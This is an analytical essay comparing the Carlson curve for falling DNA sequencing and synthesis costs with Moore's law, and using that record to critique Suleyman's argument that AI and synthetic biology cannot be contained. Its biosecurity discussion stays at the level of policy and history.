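# The Carlson Curve as a Parallel for the Spread of AI

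## What Carlson measured in 2003

The Carlson curve plots the cost or productivity of reading or writing DNA over time. It is named after the physicist Rob Carlson, who first published such plots in 2003. DNA technology became cheap very fast, and some people infer that AI will spread in the same way and prove just as hard to control. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made that argument, which starts from Carlson's numbers, in *The Coming Wave* (2023).

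### The terms

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Their order carries the instructions that a cell follows, and a human genome has about three billion bases. Sequencing means reading the order of the bases in a DNA molecule, and synthesis means making a molecule with a chosen order. The usual chemistry for synthesis adds one base at a time to a strand fixed to a surface, and it yields short strands called oligos, often a few dozen bases long. Gene synthesis means making gene-length DNA, usually by joining oligos, and is priced separately. In Carlson's data for 2003, an oligo cost about 15 cents a base and a finished gene about $4 a base.

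Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the price of a chip stays the same, the price per transistor then halves every two years, which gives a yardstick for other technologies. To compare a falling cost with it, one works out the halving time, the time in which the cost falls by half at a steady rate:

*T* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*C*₀/*C*₁)

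Here *C*₀ is the cost at the start, *C*₁ is the cost at the end and *t* is the time between them. Suppose a test costs $800 in one year and $100 six years later. The ratio *C*₀/*C*₁ is 8 and ln 2 / ln 8 is one third, so the halving time is one third of six years, or two years. For a quantity that grows, inverting the ratio in the formula gives the doubling time.

Cost, price and productivity are easy to confuse. Cost is what the maker spends, and price is what the customer pays. For years Carlson labelled his plots "cost" although they mostly showed prices, because both were changing so fast that the difference hardly mattered. He changed the label in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* (2014), after the fall had slowed. The difference matters most for writing DNA. In a 2022 post, Carlson explained that synthesis companies had often sold DNA below cost and that some went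 bankrupt doing so. A low price can therefore reflect a supplier's losses as well as a better machine.

Carlson measured productivity as the number of bases one person could read or write in a working day, without accounting for cost.

### How he got the numbers

Carlson began collecting data in the summer of 2000, as a research fellow at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley. He was writing an essay about biotechnology in 2050 for a competition run by Shell and The Economist, and he wanted figures to base his guesses on. No data set existed. Sequencing still took a lot of manual work, so its cost varied widely, while synthesis was slow, expensive and rare. He telephoned people for rough estimates of the time and effort they were putting in, and searched journal articles and technical notes for figures on instrument performance. By September 2000 he had a first version, which he calls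 very rough. The journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* published the result in 2003 as "The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies".

In an extract from the paper reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' teaching materials, *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, Carlson explains why he tracked DNA synthesis and sequencing. Researchers had recently built a working poliovirus genome from mail-order oligos, and he used the growth of synthesis capacity as a measure of how well people can manipulate living systems. He included sequencing as a way to "proofread the results of DNA synthesis".

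In the main figure, Carlson plotted bases per person per day for commercially available sequencing and synthesis instruments, alongside the number of transistors per chip. Each step up the logarithmic vertical scale multiplies the value by ten, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Bases and transistors are different units, so readers can compare the slopes of the lines but not their heights.

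Carlson plotted output per person rather than the output of the whole industry, which rises whenever more laboratories buy machines, even if the machines get no better. *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (Carlson, 2005) gives his aim as conveying a sense of how new technology was raising productivity in the lab. Output per person also seems the more natural measure for readers worried about what a small group might do. Years later, in *On DNA and Transistors*, Carlson reported that he had kept looking for a better metric and kept coming back to this one.

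One later data point shows how much the measure depends on judgement. In *Updated, um, Carlson Curve for DNA Synthesis Productivity* (2007), Carlson estimated one person's daily output using a synthesizer called the Geniom. Company representatives had told him that it made 500,000 bases a day and needed about 30 minutes of labour per run. He assumed that one person could run 16 machines in a day, presumably because 16 half-hours make an eight-hour shift. The company's figure would then give 8 million bases. Carlson thought 250,000 per machine was more realistic, which would give 4 million, but he entered 2.5 million, partly because he doubted the quality of the DNA. The machines produced single strands about 40 bases long, which still had to be joined into genes.

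The "one person" on the vertical axis is someone with the 16 machines, which would have cost just under $5 million. A rise in productivity therefore does not by itself mean that more people can afford to do the work. This is a serious limitation for an argument about proliferation (the spread of a technology to more countries, groups and individuals), and it is easy to miss in the plot.

### What the paper claimed

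In 2003, Carlson claimed that productivity in both reading and writing DNA was rising "at least as fast as Moore's Law". People often credit him with the stronger claim that the cost of DNA technology falls faster than Moore's Law. That version replaces productivity with cost, and "at least as fast" with "faster".

The table that Carlson posted in 2022 makes it possible to check the weaker claim. These are its main entries for DNA, in bases per person per day:

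| Year | Reading | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 25,600 | – |
| 1990 | – | 200 |
| 1994 | 62,400 | – |
| 1997 | 422,000 | 15,320 |
| 1999 | 576,000 | – |
| 2000 | – | 138,000 |
| 2006 | 10 million | – |
| 2007 | 200 million | 2.5 million |
| 2009 | 6 billion | – |
| 2010 | 17 billion | – |
| 2012 | 54 billion | – |

Productivity in writing DNA doubled about every 13 months from 1990 to 2000, roughly twice the pace of Moore's law. Whether reading DNA kept up with chips before 2000 depends on the starting year. Reading productivity doubled about every 19 months from 1994 to 1999, but measured from 1986 its doubling time is 2.9 years, slower than the 2.2 years listed in the same table for transistors between 1985 and 1999.

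The evidence for the paper's cost figure is even weaker, because it consists of very few points. Even the 2022 table has only twelve prices for 1990 to 2003, spread over three products. Between 1995 and 2003, the price of reading DNA fell from $1 to 5 cents a base, halving every 1.9 years. The price of oligos fell from 75 to 15 cents over the same years, halving every 3.4 years. Gene synthesis fell from $25 a base in 1999 to $4 in 2003, halving every year and a half. Compared with the price of transistors under Moore's law, the price of genes fell faster, the price of reading fell at about the same rate, and the price of oligos fell more slowly. The halving times also depend a good deal on the dates chosen. The price of reading halved every 2.5 years between 1995 and 2000, and every 1.3 years between 2000 and 2003.

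Some people doubted the trend at the time. One of the journal's reviewers was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". Carlson replies, fairly, that nobody had collected such data before, but the review pushed him to write cautiously of the "appearance" of exponential progress. He also showed the early data to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was very sceptical that it showed any exponentials. Others accepted the trend at once, including the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who worked at the next bench. Carlson has since conceded that the data were "a bit thin". The table above has seven entries from before 2003, for two lines. With so few points, Dyson's reaction looks reasonable, even though sequencing later improved far more than the early trend implied.

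### The forecast for 2010

The paper forecast that by 2010 one person could read or write about 10¹⁰ bases a day, or about three human genomes.

The forecast came true for reading. The table gives 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bases per person per day in 2010, whereas growth at the 1994 to 1999 pace would have produced fewer than 80 million. Most of the increase came after 2006, when the figure was still 10 million. *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA* (Carlson, 2018) attributes this timing to competition. Until 2006, Applied Biosystems dominated the market with one type of machine. Then several firms introduced competing instruments that worked on different chemical and physical principles. The forecast was right partly because of this change in technology, which extrapolating from the earlier points would not have shown.

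For writing DNA, the last entry is 2.5 million bases a day in 2007, short of the forecast by a factor of 4,000. Productivity would have needed to double every three months to close that gap by 2010. Another decade at the rapid pace of the 1990s would have brought it to only about 95 million bases a day. When Carlson added the 2007 figure, he thought progress had resumed after a pause that began around 2002, but the series ends there. Companies that sell DNA run their own machines and do not publish how they perform. Carlson (2025), in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, still had no new instrument or usable performance figure from after 2008.

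The writing line is flat at the end partly because data are missing. Carlson thinks productivity inside the companies must have risen substantially, and he cites a report that the instrument maker Agilent made more than 30 billion bases of single-stranded DNA a day. That is a whole company's output, on an undisclosed number of arrays (surfaces on which many different oligos grow at once), and it would match the 2003 forecast only if about three people did the work. The figure also appears to date from well after 2010. On the public evidence, the forecast for writing failed by a wide margin. Productivity inside the companies is unknown, but machines that nobody outside can buy are weak support for the claim that technology reaches everyone.

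### From data to "curve"

Carlson did not choose the name "Carlson Curve", and accounts of who did vary. In 2022 he recalled that the writer Stewart Brand saw the plots on a visit to the Berkeley institute in 2000 and was soon calling them "Carlson Curves" in talks, and that the futurist Ray Kurzweil then began referring to them too. But in January 2005 Carlson had called the name "Oliver Morton's phrase, not mine". Morton, a journalist, had just written about synthetic biology for *Wired*. The *Bioeconomy Dashboard* (2023), from Carlson's firm Planetary Technologies, credits The Economist, whose *Life 2.0* (2006) brought the phrase to a wide audience.

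The article also predicted that, if the trend held, it would be possible by the end of the decade to synthesize a string of DNA as long as the human genome in a day. At the rate Carlson recorded a year later, one person would have needed about 1,200 days and would have ended up with tens of millions of short fragments. Carlson (2006), in *Bedroom Biology in The Economist*, pointed out that the magazine had redrawn its figure from his 2003 paper, with data from 2002, and called it "questionable" to predict the course of biological technologies quantitatively. He had written much the same in a 2005 post, where he denied that he was proposing a Moore's law for biology. These statements are a little inconsistent with his 2003 paper, which gives a number for 2010. In the 2005 post he also guessed that the curves would prove a lower bound on the pace of change, but no public evidence supports this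 for DNA synthesis.

Carlson resists the comparison mainly because people planned Moore's law. A chip factory cost about $1 billion in 2000, and nobody lends that much without a schedule for repayment, so Intel set targets years ahead and organized an industry around meeting them. No one does this for DNA. As Carlson wrote in 2013, "I am simply keeping track of data". He has since accepted the name as good advertising, but he still describes the curves as data rather than a law of the universe. In 2022 he added that prices don't have to keep falling, and that the price of synthetic DNA might even rise occasionally, when suppliers can no longer afford their losses or some of their competitors have left the market.

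## How the costs of reading and writing DNA have fallen since

Since 2003, the cost of reading DNA has fallen far faster than the cost of writing it, and neither has fallen steadily. The best record of reading costs comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded. Carlson stopped keeping his own record of sequencing costs after NHGRI began publishing, and he tells everyone to use its data. His price table is still the main public source for the cost of writing DNA.

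The table below applies the halving-time formula to both sets of figures, with *t* in months. In the last column, 0.693 is ln 2 and the divisor is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the cost fell.

| What | Start | End | *t* | Fall (*C*₀/*C*₁) | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a human genome, whole series | Sept 2001: $95.3 million | May 2022: $562 | 248 | 169,500 | 248 × 0.693 / 12.04 = 14.3 months |
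| – before the new machines | Sept 2001: $95.3 million | Oct 2007: $7.15 million | 73 | 13.3 | 73 × 0.693 / 2.59 = 19.5 months |
| – fastest four years | July 2007: $8.93 million | July 2011: $10,497 | 48 | 850 | 48 × 0.693 / 6.75 = 4.9 months |
| – from then on | July 2011: $10,497 | May 2022: $562 | 130 | 18.7 | 130 × 0.693 / 2.93 = 31 months |
| Reading a million raw bases | Sept 2001: $5,292 | May 2022: $0.006 | 248 | 882,000 | 248 × 0.693 / 13.69 = 12.6 months |
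| Gene synthesis, per base | 1999: $25 | 2017: $0.02 | 216 | 1,250 | 216 × 0.693 / 7.13 = 21 months |
| Oligos, per base | 2000: $0.30 | 2017: $0.05 | 204 | 6 | 204 × 0.693 / 1.79 = 79 months (6.6 years) |

Moore's law corresponds to a halving in cost every 24 months. Over the full periods, the cost of reading DNA fell much faster than that, the price of genes slightly faster, and the price of oligos less than a third as fast. Reading's lead over Moore's law comes mostly from the four years from 2007 to 2011, and its cost has fallen more slowly than Moore's law since then.

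### Reading DNA

NHGRI's "cost per genome" is an estimate. As Kris Wetterstrand, who compiles the data, and Jonathan LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, the centres reported what they spent per megabase (a million bases), and NHGRI worked out the rest:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

The 3,000 is the length of a human genome in megabases. Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base, since single reads contain errors and have to overlap. The September 2001 figure is $5,292 × 3,000 × 6, or about $95 million. This is an estimate that nobody actually paid. Until 2009 the centres mostly sequenced other things, and real projects could cost more than the estimate. The dog genome, which is about as long as the human genome and was published in 2005, cost roughly $30 million, while NHGRI's estimate for October 2005 was $13.8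 million.

The figures include labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing, and machines written off over three years. They leave out quality control, technology development and later analysis, such as assembling the genome, finding variants and interpreting them. They can't be compared directly with the $2.7 billion cost of the Human Genome Project, which covered technology development, mapping and the genomes of several other species. The project's working draft cost about $300 million, so starting the curve at $2.7 billion makes the fall look much bigger than it was.

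Until October 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads stretches of 500 to 600 bases. In January 2008 they switched to "next-generation" machines, which soon read millions of pieces at once, each only 75 to 150 bases long. By April the cost of a raw megabase had dropped from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. The cost of a genome dropped only about fivefold, because the shorter pieces needed 30-fold coverage instead of 6-fold. By July 2011 the cost of a genome had fallen by another factor of 129.

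The break looks a little more sudden than it was. Illumina (2025), the company that came to dominate sequencing, dates the new technology to 2005, but NHGRI counted it only from 2008. The later estimates are also for a different product, because they assume that a reference genome already exists and a computer can line up the short pieces against it. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the $1,000 genome is really a "$1000 alignment". Sequencing a species for the first time costs more.

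Then the cost of sequencing a genome nearly stopped falling: it was $5,901 in April 2012 and $5,731 in October 2014. In early 2014 Carlson wrote that prices "have stopped falling precipitously". He blamed weak competition, because Illumina's machines produced so much of the world's sequence that the company was in effect setting the price. He expected no substantial decrease until a serious competitor appeared, though he allowed that Illumina's newest instruments might change that. They did. Between April and July 2015 the cost fell by two thirds, from $4,211 to $1,363, as the centres started using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines run in parallel with much the same chemistry as before. So competition matters, but a dominant firm can also cut costs sharply.

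Costs then levelled off again. A megabase cost 1.5 cents in both July 2015 and November 2018, 0.7 cents in May 2019 and 0.6 cents three years later. The cost per megabase is the safer guide for these years, because the chapter's list of costs per genome seems to contain an error. It repeats two values from 2015 under August and November 2016, and from then on is three reporting periods behind the list of costs per megabase. This barely affects the final figure, since 0.6 cents a megabase works out at $540 a genome, compared with the $562 listed.

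The series ends in May 2022. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023), which republishes it, had no later data as of November 2026. The last points also rest on very little sequencing. In each of the final two reporting periods, the centres sequenced the equivalent of about 23 human genomes, compared with about 18,000 in the busiest quarter of 2019. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will produce a single successor to the series, because laboratories now use different machines for different purposes.

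Newer prices come from manufacturers. Illumina put the price of a genome at around $200 in August 2025. In February 2026 its competitor Element Biosciences announced a machine that can deliver one for $100, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune's *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026). Genomes read in very long pieces, which are easier to assemble, cost more. Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* gives Oxford Nanopore's target as about $345. A manufacturer's headline price may not cover the labour, equipment and overheads that NHGRI counted, so these figures don't simply extend its series. Even at face value, a fall from $10,497 in July 2011 to $100 in February 2026 means a halving time of 26 months, which is close to Moore's law and far longer than five months.

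### An error in Carlson's sequencing column

Carlson's table also has a column for the price of sequencing, but it is unreliable after 2014. It lists $0.0000016 a base for 2012 to 2014 and $0.0000000016 for 2015 to 2017, a fall of exactly a thousandfold in one year. For a genome of three billion bases, the earlier price comes to $4,800, in line with NHGRI's figures. The later price comes to $4.80, but NHGRI's figure for October 2015 was $1,245.

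The number would still be about nine times too low even if Carlson switched from finished sequence, with every base read many times, to raw output. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the units. The vertical axis of the price chart in Carlson's 2018 book chapter stops at a ten-millionth of a dollar, so a price of $0.0000000016 would not fit on it. Planetary Technologies has acknowledged an error in the sequencing price in a January 2018 version of the chart, and the table may contain a similar one.

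### Writing DNA

The 21-month halving time for genes is an average that includes a slow middle period. The price halved about every 20 months from 1999 to 2009, but only every 44 months from 2009 to 2014. It then fell from 15 cents to 3 cents in two years.

Most of the early saving came from cheaper assembly of the oligos into genes. Around 2000, a base in a finished gene cost more than 80 times as much as a base in an oligo. On his blog, Synthesis (2008), Carlson observed that the gap was closing fast, and attributed this to competition among the firms that build genes and probably to new technology. By 2016, a base in a gene cost 3 cents, less than the 5 cents for a base in an oligo.

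This is possible because the oligo prices in the table are for oligos made one sequence at a time, in small columns. Suppliers can also grow up to a million different oligos on a single array and wash them off as a mixed pool. In a later post on Synthesis, Carlson cites costs of $0.00001 to $0.001 a base for array oligos, between 50 and 5,000 times less than the column price. Array oligos are generally of lower quality and harder to build with, and nobody has a price series for them. The halving time of 6.6 years therefore applies only to column-made oligos, and the price of array oligos, the cheapest raw material for genes, may have changed at a quite different rate.

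Gene synthesis prices show no sign of a further fall since 2017. Twist Bioscience's *The Power of Silicon-based DNA Synthesis* lists gene fragments from 7 cents a base pair, and complete genes, checked and ready to use, at 9 to 18 cents a base pair plus a fee for each gene. In August 2026 four suppliers advertised starting rates of 7 to 15 cents, according to BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* (2026), though difficult sequences cost more.

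All of these prices are above Carlson's 2 cents for 2017, though part of the difference may come from the units. Genes are double-stranded, and Carlson once halved a supplier's price of 34 cents a base pair to get 17 cents a base. If he did the same throughout, Twist's 7 cents becomes 3.5 cents, still more than 2. Big customers probably pay less than the list price, but extending the series from 1999 to the lowest list price of 2026 gives a halving time of about three years instead of 21 months. Carlson had already reported genes on sale for around 7 cents a base in 2013. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) likewise describes the past decade's improvements in commercial gene synthesis as modest.

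### Why writing lagged

Carlson's explanation starts with demand. Each new generation of chips contains more transistors than the last. Intel could therefore cut the price of a transistor year after year and still earn more, because the number it shipped grew faster than the price fell. If the price of DNA falls tenfold, a seller likewise has to sell ten times as much just to keep its revenue level.

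A manufacturer who makes a drug or a chemical in engineered cells needs, in principle, only one copy of the right DNA sequence, because the cells copy it as they grow and divide. Finding that sequence may take many trial versions, but after that the manufacturer needs no more synthetic DNA for that product. Gene synthesis is therefore a business of supplying prototypes. Demand for reading DNA doesn't run out in this way, because every new patient or tumour has new DNA to read.

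The market for writing DNA is correspondingly small. A market survey in the prospectus of GenScript, a large supplier, estimated worldwide sales in 2014 at $137 million for genes and $241 million for oligos. Carlson had guessed $350 million and $700 million, respectively. By comparison, a new chip factory cost about $10 billion at the time.

Suppliers hoped lower prices would create demand, but Carlson doubts it. Suppose a company spends $50 million developing a product, including $50,000 on DNA. Cutting the DNA bill to $500 saves about a tenth of one percent of the total. For a decade Carlson also heard that cheap synthetic genes would soon replace cloning, the copying and joining of existing DNA by hand, on which laboratories spend roughly $3 billion. He thinks price was only part of the obstacle, because synthetic genes also took weeks or months to arrive. Delivery has since become faster,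 and Twist Bioscience now quotes two to four business days for fragments.

Small revenues also make it hard for gene-synthesis companies to survive. In his 2018 chapter, Carlson lists three that had gone bankrupt or been bought: Codon Devices, Gen9 and Cambrian Genomics. Some of the remaining suppliers sell at a loss to attract customers for other services or to keep enough capacity for their own projects. Nearly all relied on the same decades-old chemical process. For short oligos, materials had become a minor expense compared with labour, rent and equipment, so Carlson thought only replacing the labour or the chemistry could make oligos much cheaper. Several companies are now trying to replace the chemistry with enzymes. One of them, Ansa Biotechnologies, makes pieces of DNA up to 50,000 bases long, according to the Stanford review.

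Carlson thinks the business will stay difficult until someone finds a use for DNA in which a product's value depends on how many bases it contains. His candidate is storing digital data. Until then, customers have no strong reason to buy far more DNA, and suppliers have no strong reason to keep cutting the price. This fits his warning that prices don't have to keep falling.

### The comparison with Moore's law

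NHGRI's charts, which are among the most widely copied in genetics, include a line for Moore's law. The historian Joseph November (2018), in *More than Moore's Mores*, objects that the comparison is "of two almost wholly different phenomena", even allowing for the help that faster computers gave to sequencing. He argues that its real use was to persuade people to be patient. Genomics had promised new medicine and delivered little, and in 2011 NHGRI was telling people who hoped for better health care to look beyond 2020. Americans had watched computers transform their lives, so a chart that showed sequencing improving faster than computing made the wait seem worthwhile.

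November contrasts this with an earlier failure. In 1959 the computing pioneer Robert Ledley asked the National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent agency, for $426,304 to run a biomedical computing centre for a year. He made equally grand promises, but the agency turned him down. Half a century later it was funding risky sequencing technology, and an NHGRI official boasted that "we have put Moore's law to shame". November doesn't accept the cynical view that the comparison was merely a distraction from slow clinical progress. His history makes a good case that the comparison was useful to NHGRI, though that is weaker evidence of what its staff intended.

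NHGRI gives a simpler reason for using the Moore's law line as a yardstick: people regard a technology that keeps up with it as doing very well. That seems fair if the line is used only to compare rates, because two halving times can be compared whether or not the same forces produced them.

November also finds one real similarity between DNA sequencing and the chip industry, which is that both worked towards set targets. In 2002, when sequencing a genome cost tens of millions of dollars, people at an NHGRI meeting proposed a target of $1,000, and the institute then funded years of work towards it. Carlson instead describes rival firms racing with little coordination. Both descriptions fit the record, since NHGRI's grants encouraged new methods and companies competed to sell them.

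The yardstick is misleading when used to forecast. Someone who extended the 2007 to 2011 trend would have expected a genome to cost about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022. Even Moore's law, applied from July 2011, would have given about $250, less than half of NHGRI's actual figure.

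## Suleyman's argument from falling costs to uncontainable technology

Suleyman doesn't use the Carlson curve to predict the price of DNA. He treats it as one instance of a general rule, that technologies become cheap, spread and slip out of anyone's control. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave*, never set the argument out formally, but it comes down to four premises. (Michael Bhaskar is a writer and publisher, and the "I" of the book is Suleyman.)

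1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use.
2. Technologies that are cheap and easy to use spread.
3. Once a technology has spread, nobody can contain it.
4. AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of organisms) are following this pattern faster than earlier technologies did.

If all four claims are true, nobody can contain AI or synthetic biology. Suleyman defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and, if necessary, close down a technology.

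### The argument and the seminar

The first two premises come from the opening chapter, where Suleyman calls it a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every important technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads. Demand lowers costs, which brings in more users. The extracts that make up Principus' *The Coming Wave* include his example of cars. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars by 1893 and 1,709 by 1900. Then Henry Ford introduced the Model T, and the world now has some 2 billion combustion engines. Suleyman supports the claim that containment fails with a history of failed resistance, such as the Ottoman Empire's attempt to ban the printing press. He expects AI and synthetic biology to be even harder to contain, because they develop quickly, have many uses and let small groups do great damage. Governments, companies and researchers also have strong reasons to keep developing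 them.

Suleyman qualifies his argument at the end of the opening chapter, where he writes that containment does not look possible and yet "must be possible". He means that containment is necessary, not that he has shown it can be done. He later proposes ten steps towards containment and says that it is not possible "in our current world", which leaves open whether it would be possible in a better-organized one.

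Suleyman links cheap DNA to disaster most vividly when he describes a seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, at a university he doesn't name. A professor with more than two decades of experience showed how rapidly the price of DNA synthesizers was falling. A machine small enough for a garage bench cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. Anyone with graduate-level training in biology, or the enthusiasm to learn online, could supposedly use one. The professor concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people" and needs only the motivation.

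People at the seminar objected that such diseases were surely difficult to create, and that somebody could surely secure the machines and the databases. Suleyman attributes these reactions to "pessimism aversion", his term for the tendency to look away from frightening possibilities. That may describe the mood fairly, but the objections were reasonable and concerned matters of fact. His account of the seminar contains no evidence on whether a cheap machine gives its owner a dangerous capability, or on whether anyone can control its use.

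### The billion-dollar genome

The Carlson curve appears in chapter 5. As quoted by Principus, the chapter calls it "the epic collapse in costs for sequencing DNA" and says that the cost of sequencing a human genome "fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022". *When Life Becomes a Design Problem* (2026), survival8's summary of the chapter, describes this as a millionfold drop.

The end point is right, since NHGRI's figure for May 2022 is $562. The starting point is far too high. NHGRI put the cost of a genome at about $54 million in March 2003 and $40 million that October, and even its first estimate, for 2001, was under $100 million.

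Suleyman's billion-dollar figure appears to be the cost of the first genome. The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, and in Human Progress' *The Fastest Learning Curve in History*, Eric Green, a former director of NHGRI, recalls that the first genome cost about a billion dollars. ITIF (2018), a technology think tank in Washington, gives $300 million instead. Whichever figure is right, Suleyman is comparing the cost of sequencing a genome for the first time with the cost of doing it again once the methods exist.

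The mistake makes the fall in cost look almost 19 times larger but only slightly faster. The cost fell by a factor of 1.8 million if it started at $1 billion, and by a factor of about 96,000 if it started at $54 million. Over the 230 months between March 2003 and May 2022, the halving time is 230 × 0.693 / 14.39 = 11 months with Suleyman's starting point and 230 × 0.693 / 11.47 = 14 months with NHGRI's. Both are much shorter than the 24 months of Moore's law, so his general point about sequencing still holds.

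A more serious problem is that the figure is for reading DNA, while the danger described in the seminar comes from writing it. Suleyman goes on to discuss gene synthesis and explains how it differs from sequencing. The price of a synthetic gene fell much less, by a factor of only 200 between 2003 and 2017. Security researchers have generally worried about the trend in synthesis, which is more relevant. *What Rough Beast*, a paper on synthetic biology and biosecurity, cites falling costs and rising productivity in DNA synthesis as one reason future biological warfare may not resemble the past.

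### Cheap tools and usable skill

Suleyman writes that "democratizing access necessarily means democratizing risk", a line quoted in akos.ma's *Notes About The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*. "Necessarily" is too strong, because using a tool takes more than access to it. Making DNA is one step in a long laboratory process, and much of the rest depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench rather than from published methods. The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, laboratories and trained scientists but still failed in its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s.

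One reply is that the need for skill is falling too. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, laboratory processes have become so automated that users need less and less tacit knowledge. In *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology*, Jackson, Sumner and colleagues at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific tried to measure how fast this need is falling. The US Department of Homeland Security funded their work.

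They took 22 techniques now common in molecular and cell biology, the oldest from 1937 and the newest from 2012, and searched public records for the year each one reached certain milestones. Some milestones, such as the first commercial kit, were on record. For others, they judged how much training or money a technique required at a given date. They then fitted an exponential curve to the waiting times and extended it to techniques invented in 2020 and 2030. All figures in the table are years from a technique's invention.

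| Milestone | Median | Forecast, invented in 2020 | Forecast, invented in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another laboratory reproduces it | 1 | – | – |
| A company sells equipment or reagents | 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Someone with a bachelor's degree can do it | 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| A university teaches it in laboratory classes | 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Someone with only school biology can do it | 13 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
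| A company offers it as a paid service | 16 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The results support the first two premises for techniques that succeed. They probably exaggerate how fast a typical new technique will spread, because Jackson and colleagues chose techniques that are widely used today and so left out the failures. Recent techniques have also had only a few years to reach a milestone, so only the fast ones can appear in the results. Jackson and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, because the trend holds across the whole period. The older techniques do show the trend, but after 2000 it depends on one technique, the gene-editing method CRISPR, which took four years to reach people with school biology. Two other gene-editing methods, from 2001 and 2010, have no date for that milestone, so the calculation excludes them.

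The study's data also show a difference in how reading and writing DNA spread. Jackson and colleagues date sequencing to 1977, and people with school biology could do it 15 years later. Oligo synthesis dates from 1955, but they found no evidence that people with school biology could ever do it, or that universities taught it in laboratory classes. People with a bachelor's degree could do it after 25 years, and it became a paid service after 29. This is probably because people can order oligos, so hardly anyone needs to make their own.

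The market for synthesis machines is consistent with this. In synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis Cost Data* (2022), Carlson writes that stand-alone synthesis instruments are difficult to sell. The Geniom, the last instrument in his productivity series, cost about $300,000. Benchtop machines have improved since then, but most still make oligos, which take skill to join and check. Carlson's curves don't track the price of machines, so they don't support the professor's claim that synthesizers are falling in price.

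Ordering finished DNA is easier for someone without that skill. The professor in Suleyman's story mentioned this option too, and Jackson and colleagues point out that people who can't carry out a technique may soon be able to pay a company to do it. This is a good reply to the skill objection, but only for the steps that companies sell, and the supplier can refuse the order.

### Control after a technology has spread

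Suleyman's definition of containment covers everything from monitoring a technology to closing it down, and the third premise is much more plausible for closing a technology down than for monitoring it. Nobody could quickly abolish the world's 2 billion combustion engines, but governments still license drivers, test cars for safety and limit exhaust fumes.

Suleyman could answer that an engineered pandemic might kill millions of people, while a car crash kills only a few, so control that works nearly all the time isn't good enough. He accepts that each catastrophe may be unlikely but argues that even a slim chance demands urgent attention. This argument is better than the one from an immutable law because it doesn't require containment always to fail. But it does require some idea of how likely a person with access to the tools is to also have the skill and intent to cause a catastrophe,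 which a cost curve doesn't show.

Suleyman's main example of successful containment is nuclear weapons. He credits the nuclear powers' non-proliferation policy, helped by the complexity and expense of building a bomb. Chyba and Greninger, comparing nuclear with biological weapons in 2004, emphasized that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or weapons-grade plutonium, and that even the production method best suited to proliferators was beyond the reach of non-state groups. Only eight or nine states had nuclear weapons at the time. By contrast, the spread of biotechnology seemed unstoppable to them. Carlson had similarly argued in 2003 that nuclear controls work because fissile material is scarce, and that biology has no equivalent.

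The contrast holds for cells and ordinary laboratory supplies, but less well for long pieces of synthetic DNA, which come mostly from specialized companies. These companies can do synthesis screening, which means checking each order for dangerous sequences and confirming that the customer has a legitimate purpose. In the extracts from Principus, Suleyman supports screening all DNA synthesis, calling it "a major bio-risk reduction exercise" that would not unduly restrict civil liberties. He also wants only certified developers to produce the most sophisticated synthesizers. Both proposals assume that some control is still possible as the technology spreads.

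Screening has had large gaps in practice. The US government has asked suppliers to screen orders since 2010, but compliance is voluntary. In 2024 the White House science office issued a stricter framework that would require researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. It did not cover purchases made with private money. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. The voluntary checks have also performed poorly. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped test orders that the researchers thought screening should have stopped. A customer with a benchtop machine avoids the suppliers' checks and faces none at all unless the manufacturer has built them into the machine.

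Low prices do make control harder here, but in a different way than Suleyman describes. Some suppliers already sell DNA at a loss, and screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut one that screens. A government could remove that advantage, at least within its own country, by legally requiring every supplier to screen.

### Carlson's case for openness

Carlson agrees with Suleyman that the tools will spread, but he drew the opposite conclusion about policy. In 2003 he argued that restrictions would create black markets and that open networks of researchers would be safer, since they would make it easier to know who was doing what. In *Tracking the Spread of Biological Technologies* (2008), he says that most supporters of regulation have not addressed some basic questions: whether rules can slow a potential aggressor at all, whether they will reveal threats or hide them, and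 whether they will hold back research on defences, which people need against natural diseases as well as deliberate ones.

According to a review in American Scientist, Carlson argues in his later work that attempts to suppress alcohol, marijuana and crystal methamphetamine made suppliers smarter and more savage, and that banning biotechnology would not work either. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect any country to keep biological technologies within its borders when high-school students have the tools to splice DNA.

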